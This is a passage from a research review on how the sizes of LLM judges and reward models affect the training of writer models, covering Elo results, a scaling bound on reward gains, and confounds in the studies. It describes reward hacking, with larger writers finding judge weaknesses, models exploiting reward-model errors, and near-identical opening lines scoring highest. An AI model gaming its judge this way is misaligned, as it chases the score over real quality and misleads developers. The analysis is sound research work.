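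They compared judges that give a verdict at once, trained by imitating correct verdicts, with judges that reason in writing first, trained through GRPO. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes for Reddit stories, rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess. The table gives the average of each model's five highest ratings for the six best combinations.

| Judge | Writer | Elo rating |
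|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, immediate verdict | 8 billion | 1645 |
| 14 billion, immediate verdict | 4 billion | 1630 |
| 8 billion, immediate verdict | 4 billion | 1513 |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | 4 billion | 1488 |
| 4 billion, immediate verdict | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 14 billion, with reasoning | 4 billion | 1437 |

The highest-rated writer had 8 billion parameters and was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge. It scored 178 points above the 4-billion writer trained with the same judge, which means it would win about 74% of direct comparisons between the two. A judge can therefore be useful to a model larger than itself, though part of the lead may come from the 8-billion writer having been better before training. Replacing the 4-billion judge with a 14-billion one improved the 4-billion writer by nearly as much.

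With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger writers' ratings peaked earlier and then fell. The 8-billion writer peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion writer around step 320, while the 0.6-billion and 1.7-billion writers were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 8-billion writer still reached the highest peak of the four. With an immediate-verdict judge of the same size, it kept improving until about step 450. Larger writers may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, as the previous section suggested, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

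A developer who chose the number of training steps that worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter writer with the reasoning judge would train the 8-billion-parameter writer more than 300 steps past its best point. Stopping when an independent rating starts to fall would be safer than copying the number of steps from a smaller model.

A judge's accuracy on fixed examples also did not reliably predict how well it trained writers. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the 32-billion judge about existing stories more often than the immediate-verdict judges did, but writers trained with the immediate-verdict judges reached higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. One reasoning judge also trained writers better when its accuracy was 79.2% than later in its own training, when its accuracy was 82.3%.

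A judge's usefulness also depends on how many comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how much quality a model can gain. They treat replies as having true rewards drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL distance that the model may move from its starting point, and $p$ the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The average gain is then at most

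$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so more comparisons don't help if the model may move only a little. They do help when it may move a long way, but very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 40%. The formula also suggests that $K$, which controls how far the model may move, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, the model mostly exploits the reward model's errors.

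In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human preferences and labelled up to 300,000 pairs. Reward models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters learned from these labels and then guided the choice among replies from a fixed 4-billion-parameter model. Gains grew with the square root of the logarithm of $M$ at all three sizes. A developer could therefore use a small reward model to estimate how quickly the benefit of adding comparisons will shrink. Because only one model wrote the replies, the experiments don't show how well a small reward model guides the choice among a larger model's replies.

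### Other differences between small and large models

Several of these studies changed more than the number of parameters, which makes an apparent effect of size hard to interpret. Most often, they mixed model families. In the experiments by Hasan and colleagues, the three smallest models were all versions of Llama, while three of the four largest were versions of Qwen. On EQBench3, a test of emotional understanding, the three smallest gained between 4.3 and 13.1 points from DPO, and the four largest lost between 0.3 and 2.4. Either size or family could contribute to this difference. The one large Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lost 2.1 points, which suggests that family isn't the whole explanation. The smaller models also started with much lower scores and had more room to improve.

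The starting score also matters when comparing gains in win rate, because equal gains in points don't mean equal gains in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the reward by 1 lifts a win rate of 50% to 73%, but a win rate of 90% only to 96%. In *RLSR*, the large scorer's lead over imitation on TULU was 6.0 points for both Qwen models. Converted to differences in reward, the lead was 0.61 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.43, or about 30% less, for the 32-billion-parameter one.

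To save memory, researchers often freeze a large model's original parameters and train only *adapters*, which are small sets of added parameters. Hasan and colleagues used adapters of the same rank, a setting for their capacity, at every model size. An adapter of rank 16 adds $32d$ parameters to a $d \times d$ grid of original ones, a ratio of $32/d$. That is about 1.6% when $d$ is 2,048, as in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and 0.4% when $d$ is 8,192, as in the 70-billion-parameter one. Training therefore adjusts a smaller share of parameters in the larger model, which could hide a benefit of size.

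Li trained the 7-billion-parameter model with adapters but the smaller ones in full. Li also trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways, and the scores differed by at most 1.6 points. Adapters are therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal in rankings. However, most of the scores at 3 billion parameters reflected formatting, and adapters might matter more at 7 billion.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation can make a result look more general than it is. Hasan and colleagues used one GPT-5 score both to choose the training pairs and to measure improvement at all seven model sizes. In the story-writing experiments, the 32-billion-parameter judge that rated the results had also labelled the training data for all the smaller judges. It came from the same Qwen family and gave immediate verdicts, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues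 used a different Qwen model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those by writers trained with immediate-verdict judges in only 42. With a judge and a writer of 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the writer's highest-rated stage of training began with the same line.
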